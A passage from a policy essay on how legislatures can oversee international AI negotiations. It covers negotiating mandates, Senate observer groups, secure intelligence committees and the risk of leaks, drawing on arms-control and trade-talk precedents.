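| B's parliament also rejects less than 40 hours | 36 hours | 40 hours | No agreement |

In the second row, A's parliament has moved the deal 18 hours in A's favour without having to reject anything. In the third, the two parliaments have together prevented an agreement, although both governments would gladly have signed one at 48 hours.

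Negotiators can resist a demand by saying that their legislature would reject it. Lord Hannay, a former diplomat, recalled in an April 2025 session of the House of Lords International Agreements Committee that American negotiators would say Congress would never agree to something, and that their counterparts had to take this seriously. Mario Mendez, a law professor, said that Britain had used the same argument during revisions of the EU treaties, which needed Parliament's approval. Lord Kerr, a former ambassador to Washington, was among the peers who made the same case for British negotiators in a March 2026 debate on treaty scrutiny (Hansard, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate*, 2026).

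Danish ministers also appear to see some value in parliamentary mandates. *Parliamentary Scrutiny of EU Law Proposals in Denmark*, which examined decisions from 2006 to 2008, found that ministers request a mandate when most Danish parties are united against a majority in the Council. That is when a minister would most want to show that Denmark cannot give way. By contrast, the parties that Danish minority governments rely on tend to request a mandate when they fear that the government will collude with foreign partners against the parties' interests.

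None of this proves that constraining negotiators produces better agreements. Former diplomats remember the tactic being used, but they can't know what the other side would have conceded without it. Any gains are also likely to be modest. Katja Ziegler, another law professor, told the Lords committee that most countries can make the same argument, so a British vote would mainly put Britain on equal terms. Mendez added that a country of three million people would get little from citing its parliament if the United States demanded data on air passengers. Britain might gain something in talks with countries of its own size, but probably much less with the United States or China.

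### Revealed limits, lost time and deadlock

The strongest objection to mandates is that they may reveal how far a government is prepared to go. Whether this does any harm depends on how strict the limit is. If Country B learns that A's parliament will reject anything above 36 hours, it can hold out for 36, which is still better for A than the 48 hours it would have got without a limit. But if a committee privately authorises A's negotiators to accept up to 60 hours and a member leaks this, B can hold out for 60. A parliament can therefore safely announce a strict limit, provided the other side can still accept it, but should keep a generous one secret.

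Publishing aims is less dangerous than publishing limits. According to Hansard, Lord Lilley, a Conservative peer, complained in the same debate that he knew more about the EU's aims in its current talks with Britain than about his own government's, because the EU often publishes its mandates. He wanted Parliament to debate the British mandate at the outset. Bartels distinguished rules about values, such as minimum environmental standards, which governments can usually discuss openly, from figures such as the customs duty on beef. In AI talks, the first group would include the principle that independent experts should test models, and the second would include the number of hours a government would accept before an incident is reported.

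Baroness Verma, a member of the Lords committee, worried that sharing more information would prolong negotiations that already take years. Jones replied that it need not, and that legislators who had followed the talks would be better prepared when the text arrived. That is probably true of trade agreements that take years to negotiate, but it is less clear for talks that last a few weeks.

Lord McDonald, who once ran the Foreign Office, said that legislators' involvement had been "neither clear nor welcome" when he was negotiating treaties. He explained that by the time a difficult text is finished, nobody wants to reopen it with the other side. His objection applies mostly to late involvement. Ziegler noted that consulting legislators early also limits them, because it becomes harder to reject a treaty over a problem they could have raised at the start. Early influence carries a similar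 commitment in Denmark, where parties that do not object to a mandate also agree to support any legislation needed afterwards, according to the French Senate's *Ms Lotte Rickers Olesen*, an account by the Danish parliament's representative to the EU.

Deadlock is rare. Mendez told the Lords committee that the US Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds vote, had rejected more than a dozen in over a century. He believed the European Parliament had refused three, and that the French parliament had not voted against one since the 1950s. These figures leave out agreements that governments abandoned because they expected to lose, such as the charter of the International Trade Organization, which Bartels said Congress was about to refuse.

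Legislators can also weaken a negotiator's position by limiting the government's options. Lilley argued that Parliament did this in the Brexit talks by passing a law in 2019 that stopped the government from walking away. In Putnam's terms, the law enlarged Britain's win-set by making almost any deal preferable to the alternative. The government nevertheless obtained changes to the withdrawal agreement the month after the law took effect, so the damage is open to dispute. But the logic is sound, and a parliament that insists on an AI agreement whatever its terms will probably get a worse one.

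### An incident channel and a testing standard

AI talks can move much faster than trade talks. The White House promised the next exchange of the Super Intelligence Dialogue within about two months of announcing it. Under the notice period in the 2015 trade law, American officials would have had to wait three months before beginning talks.

The Danish procedure is quick enough because the committee meets nearly every week, hears the minister's proposal orally and can hold extra meetings. For an incident channel, the committee could decide in one session which events officials should report, how quickly, and how much technical detail they may share. Officials could then handle an emergency within those limits without asking for permission again.

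But the Danish and Finnish systems cover EU business, plus World Trade Organization matters in Denmark's case, so they wouldn't apply to a channel that either country set up directly with Washington. The Danish government also seldom asks for a mandate before EU summits, because leaders don't usually take formal decisions at them. Instead, the prime minister informs the committee of the government's views beforehand, and the government reports back the following week. A declaration like the Manchester Compact would probably be handled the same way. Finland's right to information suits such declarations better, since it applies whether or not the result is binding.

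Under Article 218, a binding agreement on testing standards would probably need Parliament's consent, because it would overlap with the EU's own AI law. MEPs would have less control over later changes. If the agreement set up a joint body to update the tests, the Council would decide the EU's position in that body, and Parliament would only have to be informed. A binding incident channel might count as pure security policy, in which case MEPs would have a right to information but no vote.

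If either took the form of a memorandum, Article 218 would not apply. The EU already makes agreements of this kind. In April 2026, a Council of the EU agenda (2026) listed preparations to authorise the signing of a non-binding memorandum with the United States on critical minerals. The agenda provided for a written procedure, which doesn't require ministers to meet, and Parliament's consent was not needed.

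The American bargain has a different weakness, because presidents accept the duties to consult in return for a fast vote, which is useful only if an agreement needs legislation. A channel for warning Beijing about an escaped model does not need legislation, but a testing standard might, for example if the United States agreed to accept British safety tests in place of ones that its own law required. Congress could then offer a fast vote in return for negotiating objectives and regular consultation. It would want to shorten the 90-day notice. It would also want to reconsider the trade system's practice of showing drafts to cleared industry advisers, since for AI those advisers would include the companies whose models the standard covers.

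The Danish rule on fundamental changes may be the most useful one to copy for a testing standard. A committee that had to approve every new test would soon fall behind. It could instead approve the standard's purpose and its minimum safeguards, such as pre-release testing by people the developer does not employ. Ministers would need a new mandate only if they wanted to weaken one of those.

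## Informal observer and working groups of legislators

American trade law and Article 218 have given legislators rights to follow some negotiations. No similar law covers the US-China dialogue or the G20's talks on AI, but legislators can still follow such talks if the executive lets them. An observer group consists of legislators who follow a negotiation, and sometimes attend it, without negotiating themselves. The best-documented example is the Senate Arms Control Observer Group, which began work in 1985.

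### Senators in Geneva

Presidents have sometimes put members of Congress on their negotiating teams. William McKinley appointed three senators to negotiate a treaty with Spain in 1898. Woodrow Wilson took no senators to the Paris peace conference, and many people saw that as one reason why the Treaty of Versailles failed in the Senate. But a senator on the team may have to follow the president's instructions and then vote on the result as an independent legislator. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) describes observer status as a compromise between putting legislators on the team and leaving them out.

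On 3 January 1985, the opening day of a new Congress, the Senate unanimously passed a resolution from its Republican leader, Bob Dole, and its Democratic leader, Robert Byrd. The next day the two leaders named five senators from each party to observe arms talks with the Soviets, according to the Office of Senator Bob Dole's *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985). Both leaders also belonged to the group. Byrd wanted negotiators to hear senators' informal reactions before making final decisions.

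President Ronald Reagan's administration welcomed the idea, and the group attended the opening of the US-Soviet talks in Geneva on 12 March, less than ten weeks after the resolution. Its members told the press that they wanted to avoid repeating the 1970s, when three presidents signed arms control treaties that the Senate never approved. *Senate Arms Control Observers Hail Start of New Talks* (Office of Senator Bob Dole, 1985) states that the members would not act as negotiators.

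In Geneva, members of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group questioned the American negotiators in confidence and offered advice. They could also talk informally with the Soviet delegates. In Washington, the group held regular closed briefings for senators and staff, and some staff could read classified papers, according to *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

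Senators took turns travelling to the talks, usually with six or more visiting each round. Only three went in May 1986, because others were busy with election campaigns. The three told reporters that the talks had made "very slow" progress on medium-range missiles and none on long-range weapons or space defences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators Expect Summit in '86, Possibly in California* (1986). The public therefore learned roughly how the talks were going without seeing either side's proposals.

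The Senate approved the treaty on medium-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and the START treaty on long-range weapons by 93 to 6 in 1992. FAS credits the group with some of this success but admits that its influence is hard to demonstrate, because both parties supported arms control in those years. Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican and original member of the group, voted against the 1988 treaty, although FAS reports that every original member voted for it.

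The group's founders may also have overestimated what consultation could have achieved in the 1970s. The Senate shelved the SALT II treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and better briefings would not have prevented that. Senators also had an observer group for climate talks from 1991, yet the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did not meet conditions the Senate had set five months earlier. Observers can tell a president that the Senate will reject a text, but the president may sign it anyway.

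### The National Security Working Group

In March 1999 the Senate turned the observer group into the National Security Working Group. The resolution made the group's members official observers at talks on weapons, missile defences and export controls, encouraged them to meet foreign legislators, and raised the group's budget from $380,000 to $500,000 (Congressional Record, 1999). The Republican leader, Trent Lott, said the change would "enhance" Senate oversight (U.S. Senate, 1999), but FAS argues that he wanted to reduce the Senate's focus on arms control.

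Congressional interest in arms control was already falling. Amy Woolf, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, observed at the time that few members of Congress followed formal arms control agreements, and that a growing share of those few thought the agreements harmed American security (Woolf, in *Arms Control in the 106th Congress*). President George W. Bush then pursued few binding agreements, so the working group had little to observe and was mostly dormant for nearly a decade.

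The Senate group started meeting again in 2009, when the Obama administration was negotiating the New START treaty with Russia. About half of the invited senators came to its briefings, but only two travelled to observe the talks. Jon Kyl, the leading Republican, opposed much of Obama's arms control policy and used the meetings to expose weaknesses in the treaty in front of his colleagues. Senate staff responded by opening the meetings to every member of the armed services and foreign relations committees and making sure a senior Democrat was there to answer him.

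The Senate approved New START in December 2010, but only 13 Republicans voted for it, including just four from the group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Thoughts on Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Arms Control* (2013) concludes that party leaders should choose members who are "serious about the process". It also notes that the original group had years to build support before any vote, while senators had to decide on New START quickly.

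Choosing members more carefully might have made the meetings calmer, but a group without Kyl would have told the administration much less about the opposition it faced, and his colleagues would probably have trusted the group's conclusions less. Carl Levin, a Democrat who chaired some of the meetings, thought they had helped by letting officials answer senators' concerns before the treaty was final. The bigger change since the 1980s was that many Republicans no longer wanted such treaties, and no choice of members could have changed that.

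### The AI Insight Forums

The Senate tried a different informal arrangement in 2023. Its majority leader, Chuck Schumer, believed that ordinary hearings would not work for AI. He wanted experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door*. Two senators from each party hosted nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. The forums dealt with domestic legislation, so they are better evidence about closed meetings than about how legislators can follow negotiations.

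More than 65 senators attended the first US Senate AI Insight Forum, where they were not allowed to ask questions. Around 60% of the 22 guests came from well-known technology companies (Miller, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, 2023). Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, complained that technology billionaires were discussing regulation with senators in private, according to Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023).

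Later forums had more varied guests, but fewer senators attended. Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any part of the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks. The ninth, on national security, had 21 guests, two of them from civil society groups and one from a trade union.

Guests still saw advantages in meeting privately. *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Mike Capps, who runs an AI company, thought privacy kept the discussion focused because no senator was trying to produce a clip for television. Capps also found the senators well informed and saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes.

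Outsiders had to rely on official statements and whatever guests chose to disclose. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told the journalist Miller that the guests who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the question. This helps in judging what senators heard, but the public knows it only because Russell told Miller.

### European and British working groups

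Members of the European Parliament set up their own group to monitor how the EU applies its AI Act. Two committees proposed it in 2024 because they were worried about staffing at the European Commission's AI Office and about the role of civil society, according to CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation*. The committees chose Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who come from different parties, as co-chairs. Kroet (2024) reported in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers* that members of the legal affairs committee also take part.

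In January 2025 Benifei gave one of the parent committees an early report on the Act. Agence Europe's *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources* records the groups' criticism. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, he and McNamara later welcomed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI but worried about how it would work. A similar group would suit the implementation stage of an international agreement.

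McNamara has since taken charge of Parliament's work on a package of changes to the Act, according to the IAPP's *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*. His experience should help him write better rules, but a leader of the monitoring group is now helping to write the law the group monitors.

British ministers made a much weaker proposal while trying to pass a data bill in 2025. MPs and peers were demanding protection for writers, musicians and artists whose work AI companies use for training. On 6 June 2025 Peter Kyle, the science secretary, wrote to committee chairs proposing a cross-party working group on AI and copyright. He promised it would give Parliament "a voice directly into" his department, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).

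The invitations reached general committee inboxes that evening, four days before the Commons was due to debate the bill. By Saturday morning a broadcast had presented the committees' participation as settled. On 10 June the chairs of the Liaison Committee and the culture and science committees sent Kyle a joint letter, which the Liaison Committee (2025) published that afternoon. The chairs called the communication "haphazard at best" and said the proposal was unclear about the group's status, who could join, how much time it would take and what it would produce. Two of the committees were already working together on the same subject under the same title, and the chairs wanted to avoid confusion between helping ministers consult and holding them to account (Beyond the Vote, *Joint letter from the Chairs of the Liaison Committee*, 2025).

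Kyle apologised on 19 June for failing to consult the chairs "in our haste". Beyond the Vote reports that he also said his own department would manage the group. This arrangement confirmed the chairs' concern. MPs in such a group might give ministers good advice, but they would depend on the department to set the group's agenda, provide its papers and probably call its next meeting.

The parliamentary working group was also slow to start. Ministers held the first meeting of separate working groups for outside interests, including industry representatives, on 16 July, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About three months later, in October, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told MPs that the government was still setting up the parliamentary group (Westminster Brief's *Creative Copyright*).

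### What informality offers and what it costs

An informal group can start quickly if party leaders agree. Dole and Byrd chose their observers in a day, without needing a law. A small group can also give each party equal weight, as theirs did even though Republicans controlled the Senate. Officials may speak more openly to a few senators they know than in a televised hearing, and the senators can meet people a committee could not summon, such as foreign negotiators.

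That access depends on the other side's willingness to meet. In July 2026 a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its first trip to China in seven years. It met officials, think-tank experts and business representatives in Beijing and Shanghai, but Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that some of China's leading technology companies declined to see it. The commission's status as a body established by US law did not secure those meetings. Its vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called the refusals "itself a data point". They are fairly weak evidence, since the companies may have been following Beijing's wishes or protecting themselves during a dispute over the copying of American models.

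Critics have good reasons to distrust informal groups. The executive may choose the members or decide what they see. Observers have no legal right to documents, and closed meetings can leave almost no public record. Members may also become attached to a deal after following it for years. The arms control observers' 1985 report endorsed the administration's efforts when the talks had barely begun. Wallop and Kyl did not become attached in this way, but both were sceptical of arms control anyway.

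Clear terms of reference could deal with much of this.

| Objection | Terms that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The executive chooses the members | Party leaders or committees choose equal numbers from government and opposition, and the executive cannot remove anyone |
| Members have no right to papers | Officials agree in writing to brief the group before and after each round, and to show it any draft they have given the other side |
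| The public has no record | The group publishes the date, attendance and subjects of each meeting within two weeks, and reports regularly to the full chamber |
| Members become committed to the deal | Observers make no promises about their votes, can publish dissenting views, and leave the formal review of the final text to a committee they do not control |

The promise to provide papers is the weakest of these terms because nobody can enforce it. Its main value is that it makes a refusal obvious. If officials stop briefing the group, both co-chairs can tell the Senate, which would be harder for a president to dismiss than a complaint from the opposition alone. The group would also need rules for classified material and a ban on company money for its staff or travel.

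### An observer group for the US-China dialogue

The Senate could follow Dole and Byrd's timing and create such a group when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The group would need a new remit, because the 1999 resolution covered export controls, which might include limits on selling chips to China, but not tests of AI models or a channel for reporting AI incidents.

A group of twelve senators would be enough, with one from each party on each of six committees: Foreign Relations, Finance, Banking, Armed Services, Intelligence and Commerce. This would combine the committees that oversee the Treasury with those with expertise in the subject. The House should have a parallel group, as it did for START, because any agreement may need new laws or money instead of a treaty vote, and representatives would have as much say over those as senators.

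Before each round, Treasury and State Department officials would brief the group on their aims. One senator from each party would travel with the delegation. The senators would not have to attend every session, since their presence might make a small meeting awkward, but the negotiators would brief them the same day. They could press for answers to the questions about the incident channel that the September fact sheet left open, and ask who would answer a warning at night. Afterwards they would brief other senators privately and publish a short account of the topics and any unresolved disagreement, leaving out negotiating positions and technical weaknesses.

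Persuading the administration to agree will be harder. Reagan wanted treaties that the Senate would approve, so he had a strong reason to involve senators early. Trump needs them less, as the Shenzhen understanding showed. Senators could instead offer him support from both parties, which would make the next president less likely to drop the agreement. A more lasting agreement might also make Chinese promises easier to obtain. Senators could also use Congress's leverage over export controls and spending. These incentives are weaker than a treaty vote, and the White House may well refuse.

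Britain could use a smaller version for the Manchester Compact. The parliamentary committee leading on the G20 could appoint two MPs from the governing party and two from the opposition to follow officials' preparatory meetings. Andy Burnham has a reason to let them in because he wants public support for the Compact. A few more people would also matter less at a G20 meeting than in a room with only two delegations. Ministers should agree the terms with the committee's chair before announcing anything, and let Parliament issue the invitations.

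## Secret briefings and the risk of leaks

An observer group works only if officials trust its members with secrets. Some legislatures have gone further and set up a small secure committee, whose members may receive classified information under secrecy rules. They created these committees to oversee intelligence agencies rather than diplomats, so the committees are an imperfect fit for AI negotiations.

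### Secure committees in three countries

Britain's version is the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which has nine members from both Houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, with some attention to cross-party balance (Institute for Government, *The Intelligence and Security Committee*). Parliament then appoints them, and they elect their own chair.

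The Intelligence and Security Committee can require information from the bodies it oversees, but a Secretary of State can refuse to provide it. Until 2013 the heads of the agencies could also refuse, according to the explanatory notes to Part 1 of the Justice and Security Act. Ministers may withhold sensitive details of sources, methods and operations, and anything a foreign government supplied and does not want shared. The restriction on foreign material could matter a lot for AI, since Britain may well depend on American agencies for much of what it knows about Chinese laboratories. The committee has no right to information on current operations, but it says it has examined them "on numerous occasions" with ministers' agreement.

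By law, the US president must keep the intelligence committees in both chambers of Congress "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For an exceptionally sensitive covert action, the president may instead tell only the "Gang of Eight": the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Since 2010 the president has had to give the committees' other members at least a general description, and to reconsider the restriction within 180 days.

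Canada created its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians in 2017. It consists of MPs and senators but is not legally a committee of Parliament.

| | Britain | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | The prime minister nominates, Parliament appoints | Party leaders in each chamber | The cabinet, on the prime minister's recommendation |
| What the executive may withhold | Sensitive details of sources, methods and operations; some foreign information | Full details of some covert actions, from all but eight members | Cabinet papers, some operational details, certain police investigations |
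| Who controls publication | The prime minister can insist on cuts | The committee can vote to publish; if the president objects, the full chamber can decide | The prime minister can order cuts |
| What members may tell colleagues | Only what the cleared report contains | Classified material under committee rules, but not Gang of Eight briefings | Only what the cleared report contains |

The American rule formally allows legislators to override a president's objection to publication, but neither chamber of Congress is known to have done so. In Britain and Canada, a prime minister who is leading a negotiation could order cuts to a report criticising it, though only on security or similar grounds.

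### Whether AISI and AI talks fall within the British committee's remit

AISI is probably outside the remit of the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC). The *Justice and Security Act 2013* lets the committee oversee MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It can examine other intelligence or security work only if a memorandum of understanding with the prime minister covers it. It now also oversees Defence Intelligence, the National Cyber Force, two Cabinet Office bodies and part of the Home Office, but not AISI. The ISC (2023) asked to cover more units in policy departments, such as two in the science department that dealt with telecoms security and disinformation. AISI was about a month old at the time.

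There is a good case for adding the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the remit of the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC). Kyle (2025), explaining the institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security", told the chair of the Commons science committee that it focused on risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that AISI would also work with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre is part of GCHQ, so the ISC can ask about the centre's side of any joint work, but it cannot demand information about AISI's side.

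AISI's move to the Cabinet Office does not settle whether the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) will oversee it. The ISC's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes a discouraging precedent. The Investment Security Unit, which assesses foreign takeovers, moved into a Cabinet Office body that the ISC already oversaw, but scrutiny of the unit stayed with the Commons business committee, which cannot routinely handle classified papers.

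The ISC maintains that it oversees all security work across government, including work the memorandum doesn't list. That seems to conflict with the wording of the Act, though ministers promised something close to it in 2012. The simplest solution would be to add AISI to the list. Ministers added the National Cyber Force by letter in April 2020, so Andy Burnham and the committee could presumably do the same for AISI without a new law.

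The committee would need more staff to take on AISI. For 2024–25 the Cabinet Office funded only nine posts, down from 15 in 2013, although ministers later agreed to an increase. The Cabinet Office also employs those staff and, according to the committee, had put them under "exceptional pressure". If the committee took on AISI, its staff would have to examine another part of their own employer.

AI negotiations fit the ISC's remit less well than AISI does. The ISC could ask what GCHQ had advised on an incident channel, or examine the National Security Secretariat's part in the talks. It has no general right to scrutinise diplomats' work, so most work on the Manchester Compact would probably be outside its remit. Canada's committee can review any department's activities related to national security or intelligence, so ministers don't have to update a list whenever they create a new unit. A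 Canadian minister can still block a review of a current operation if the review would harm national security.

The American rules leave a similar gap. The Treasury's talks with China are neither an intelligence activity nor a covert action, so the president has no duty to brief the intelligence committees on them. If the defence and intelligence exemption keeps an arrangement out of the State Department's monthly reports, members of Congress would have to request a classified briefing on it.

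British ministers have disputed that only the ISC can handle such material. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), the government told MPs that, under official guidance, classification is no reason to withhold information from a parliamentary committee. The ISC points out that select committees lack the vetted staff, computer systems and storage to handle secrets routinely. Both may be right, since a subject committee might manage an occasional briefing but not a regular supply of papers. The planned committee on nuclear spending is a possible model for more regular access. The Cabinet Office intends to set it up under the Commons' own rules, with "necessary controls" but without an Act of Parliament.

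Much of AISI's work needs no such arrangements. Its staff gave evidence in public alongside senior officials on 13 October 2026, after the whistleblowers and companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

### Intelligence, bargaining positions and company secrets

AI talks involve state intelligence, bargaining positions and company information. A leak of each would do a different kind of damage.

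Suppose Britain knows how far a Chinese laboratory has progressed because someone there talks to MI6. If a newspaper published what that person said, Chinese investigators might identify them within days. Britain would lose its source, who could be imprisoned or killed. Other people would be less willing to help, and the damage could last for decades.

A bargaining position loses most of its value once the parties sign. A leak just before the final round could show the other side how much more it could demand, while a leak of the same document a year later might only embarrass a minister. Positions on AI may stay sensitive for longer than most, because governments that expect to revise the technical limits every few months will soon be negotiating again. Even then, officials could release old positions once revisions to the agreement had made them out of date.

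Company information includes release plans, training methods and the weaknesses that testers find in models. If a prompt makes a model explain how to produce a pathogen, publishing that prompt is immediately dangerous. The danger may end once the developer blocks the prompt, which could take hours or months. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot repair the copies people already have. The business committee heard that companies cannot reliably recall some models once people have copied them widely, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

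A leak of test results could also lead developers to withdraw AISI's access to their models, which they provide voluntarily. That access is already fragile. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that the White House lifted its restrictions on British testing after the AI minister lobbied against them.

Committees can do useful work without the most dangerous details.

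| Secret | What a committee needs to know | What it can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| State intelligence | The agencies' conclusions and how confident they are | Sources, methods and raw reports |
| Bargaining positions | The government's aims and the safeguards it will not give up | The last concession it would make |
| Company information | How serious a weakness is and whether the developer has fixed it | The steps for exploiting it |

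Sometimes members will need more than this. If they doubt that a weakness is real, for example, a technical adviser with clearance could examine the evidence for them.

### Whether legislators leak more than officials

There is little systematic evidence on whether legislators leak more than officials do, though officials often cite leaks as a reason to keep legislators out. Investigators seldom identify the source of a leak, and governments don't publish complete records of the leaks they detect. Martin Linsky's *Impact* (1986), a study of how the press affects American policymaking, surveyed senior federal officials, and 42% said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak information to the press. This suggests that leaking was normal among officials, but the survey gives no comparable figure for legislators.

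The great majority of American leak prosecutions have involved people who worked for the executive branch or its contractors. No member of Congress has been convicted of leaking classified information. The best-known recent case from Congress involved James Wolfe, the Senate intelligence committee's security director, who pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contact with a reporter. He was not charged with disclosing classified information.

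The difference is probably smaller than these records suggest. Around four million Americans hold security clearances, while Congress has 535 voting members, so officials would account for most leaks even if each legislator were far less careful. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. On the other hand, legislators, unlike the executive, cannot declassify something when publicity is useful. The Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) records that Burnham received AISI's warning letter on 29 November and quoted it in public the next day, a disclosure nobody would call a leak.

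The risk added by briefing a few legislators depends partly on how many people already know the secret. Suppose 300 officials know a government's negotiating position, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it during the talks. The chance of at least one leak is about 26%. Adding 12 legislators who are each twice as likely to leak raises it to about 28%, or to about 34% if they are ten times as likely. If only ten officials knew the position, adding the same 12 legislators at twice the officials' rate would raise the risk from 1% to more than 3%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that legislators add relatively little risk to widely shared negotiating papers and a good deal to closely held intelligence.

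People in both the executive and the legislature have leaked confidential information. In April 2019 a newspaper reported a decision by Britain's National Security Council about letting the Chinese company Huawei help build 5G networks. The prime minister, Theresa May, sacked her defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, over the leak, though he denied being the source. In March 2023 Canada's *Globe and Mail* published an article by an anonymous security official explaining why they had leaked information about foreign interference. The US senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate intelligence committee in 1987 after showing a reporter an unclassified but confidential draft report on the Iran-Contra affair.

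### The TTIP reading rooms

The EU and the United States began negotiating a trade agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), in 2013. The European Commission started publishing many of its own proposals in 2015, but the American positions stayed secret. In December that year, all members of the European Parliament gained access to the joint texts in secure reading rooms.

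Members of the German Bundestag could not read the negotiating texts for TTIP, the proposed trade agreement between the EU and the United States, until February 2016. They could then read them for two hours at a time in a room in the economics ministry with eight computers. They had to leave their phones outside and could not bring advisers. They could take notes but not copy passages, and they could not tell voters what they had read. This arrangement met the demand for access, but a member with no training in trade law would have struggled to find the important clauses in hundreds of pages of technical English.

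On 2 May 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of the texts. Nobody has publicly identified the source, who could have been an official, a legislator or someone else with access. The public could compare the two sides' wording for the first time. The press focused on American pressure over food standards and Washington's reluctance to ease imports of European cars unless the EU bought more American farm products.

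The EU's trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, called many of the headlines about the leaked TTIP texts "a storm in a teacup", because the texts showed opening positions rather than agreed results. The next day President François Hollande said that France would reject the agreement as it stood. But negotiators met again in July and October, and the talks stopped only after Donald Trump's election in November. More than three million people had signed a petition against TTIP and a similar deal with Canada before the leak. The leak probably strengthened the opposition, but there is little reason to think it ended the negotiations.

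Disclosing the joint text gave neither side much of an advantage, since both had already seen it. An internal EU note on the state of the talks was more sensitive because it contained the Commission's own assessment. A government deciding what to show legislators should treat these two kinds of document differently.

### The stolen trade papers of 2019

On 27 November 2019, two weeks before a British general election, the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn held up 451 pages of official papers at a press conference. They recorded preliminary trade talks between Britain and the United States from 2017 to 2019. The papers had been on the website Reddit since October and had attracted little attention, so this was not a clear case of a legislator exposing a government's secrets.

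Reuters reported in 2020 that hackers had taken the papers from an email account belonging to Liam Fox, the trade secretary until July 2019. An opposition leader made the papers famous after the hack, which the British government later attributed to Russian intelligence.

Corbyn said the leaked documents proved that the National Health Service was for sale. They showed that American officials had brought up drug patents and prices, but not that Britain had agreed to anything. The Americans had also refused to discuss climate change as part of a deal. The governing Conservatives, who had already promised to keep the health service out of any agreement, won the election easily. The leak did not prevent formal talks, which opened the following May. Drug prices were a real issue, however, and in December 2025 Britain agreed with the United States to pay more for new medicines.

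The most serious harm was that a foreign intelligence service had put confidential papers into a British election campaign. Greater openness would not have stopped the theft. But if ministers had given Parliament a summary of each round of talks, including what the Americans had asked for, the papers would have revealed less and voters could have judged Corbyn's claim more easily.

### What the usual safeguards achieve

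A small committee makes it easier to protect information and trace a leak, but it also limits the range of expertise among members. Members of the Gang of Eight hold their seats because of their leadership positions, so there is no reason to expect any of them to understand how testers evaluate an AI model.

Criminal penalties are probably a stronger deterrent for British members than for American ones. Under section 1 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, ISC members who disclose intelligence information without authority can go to prison for up to two years, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the disclosure caused damage. Canadian members face similar restrictions for life and cannot rely on parliamentary privilege, the immunity that normally covers what members say in Parliament. No ISC member has been prosecuted for a leak since the committee was created in 1994, though some leaks may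 have gone undetected.

Officials can also mark each copy of a document to make it traceable, but retyping the text can remove the marks. Greenpeace said that someone had altered its copies of the leaked TTIP documents to make them identifiable, so it retyped the text before publishing it. Marking may still help officials catch a careless leaker who passes on a photograph.

Delayed publication suits bargaining positions especially well because they stop being sensitive at a fairly clear point. A committee could agree to keep a negotiating mandate secret until the agreement is signed, then publish it automatically. If governments revise the agreement often, the committee could publish each old position after the next revision. Model weaknesses need a different rule, such as publication after the developer confirms a fix and AISI has checked it.

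### Members who know but cannot speak

Secrecy can leave legislators responsible for something they cannot judge. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a restricted briefing on a programme that let the National Security Agency monitor communications without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he could not consult staff or lawyers, he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as evidence of his concerns. When the programme became public in 2005, the administration defended it partly by pointing out that it had briefed congressional leaders.

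A briefing on a dangerous AI model could easily put members in the same position. They would need at least one adviser who had clearance and understood the subject, even if that meant one more person could leak.

Members who understand a secret may still be unable to warn anyone else. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not explain why. Two years later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the government had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Wyden's warning had alerted some specialists, but it gave voters little they could act on.

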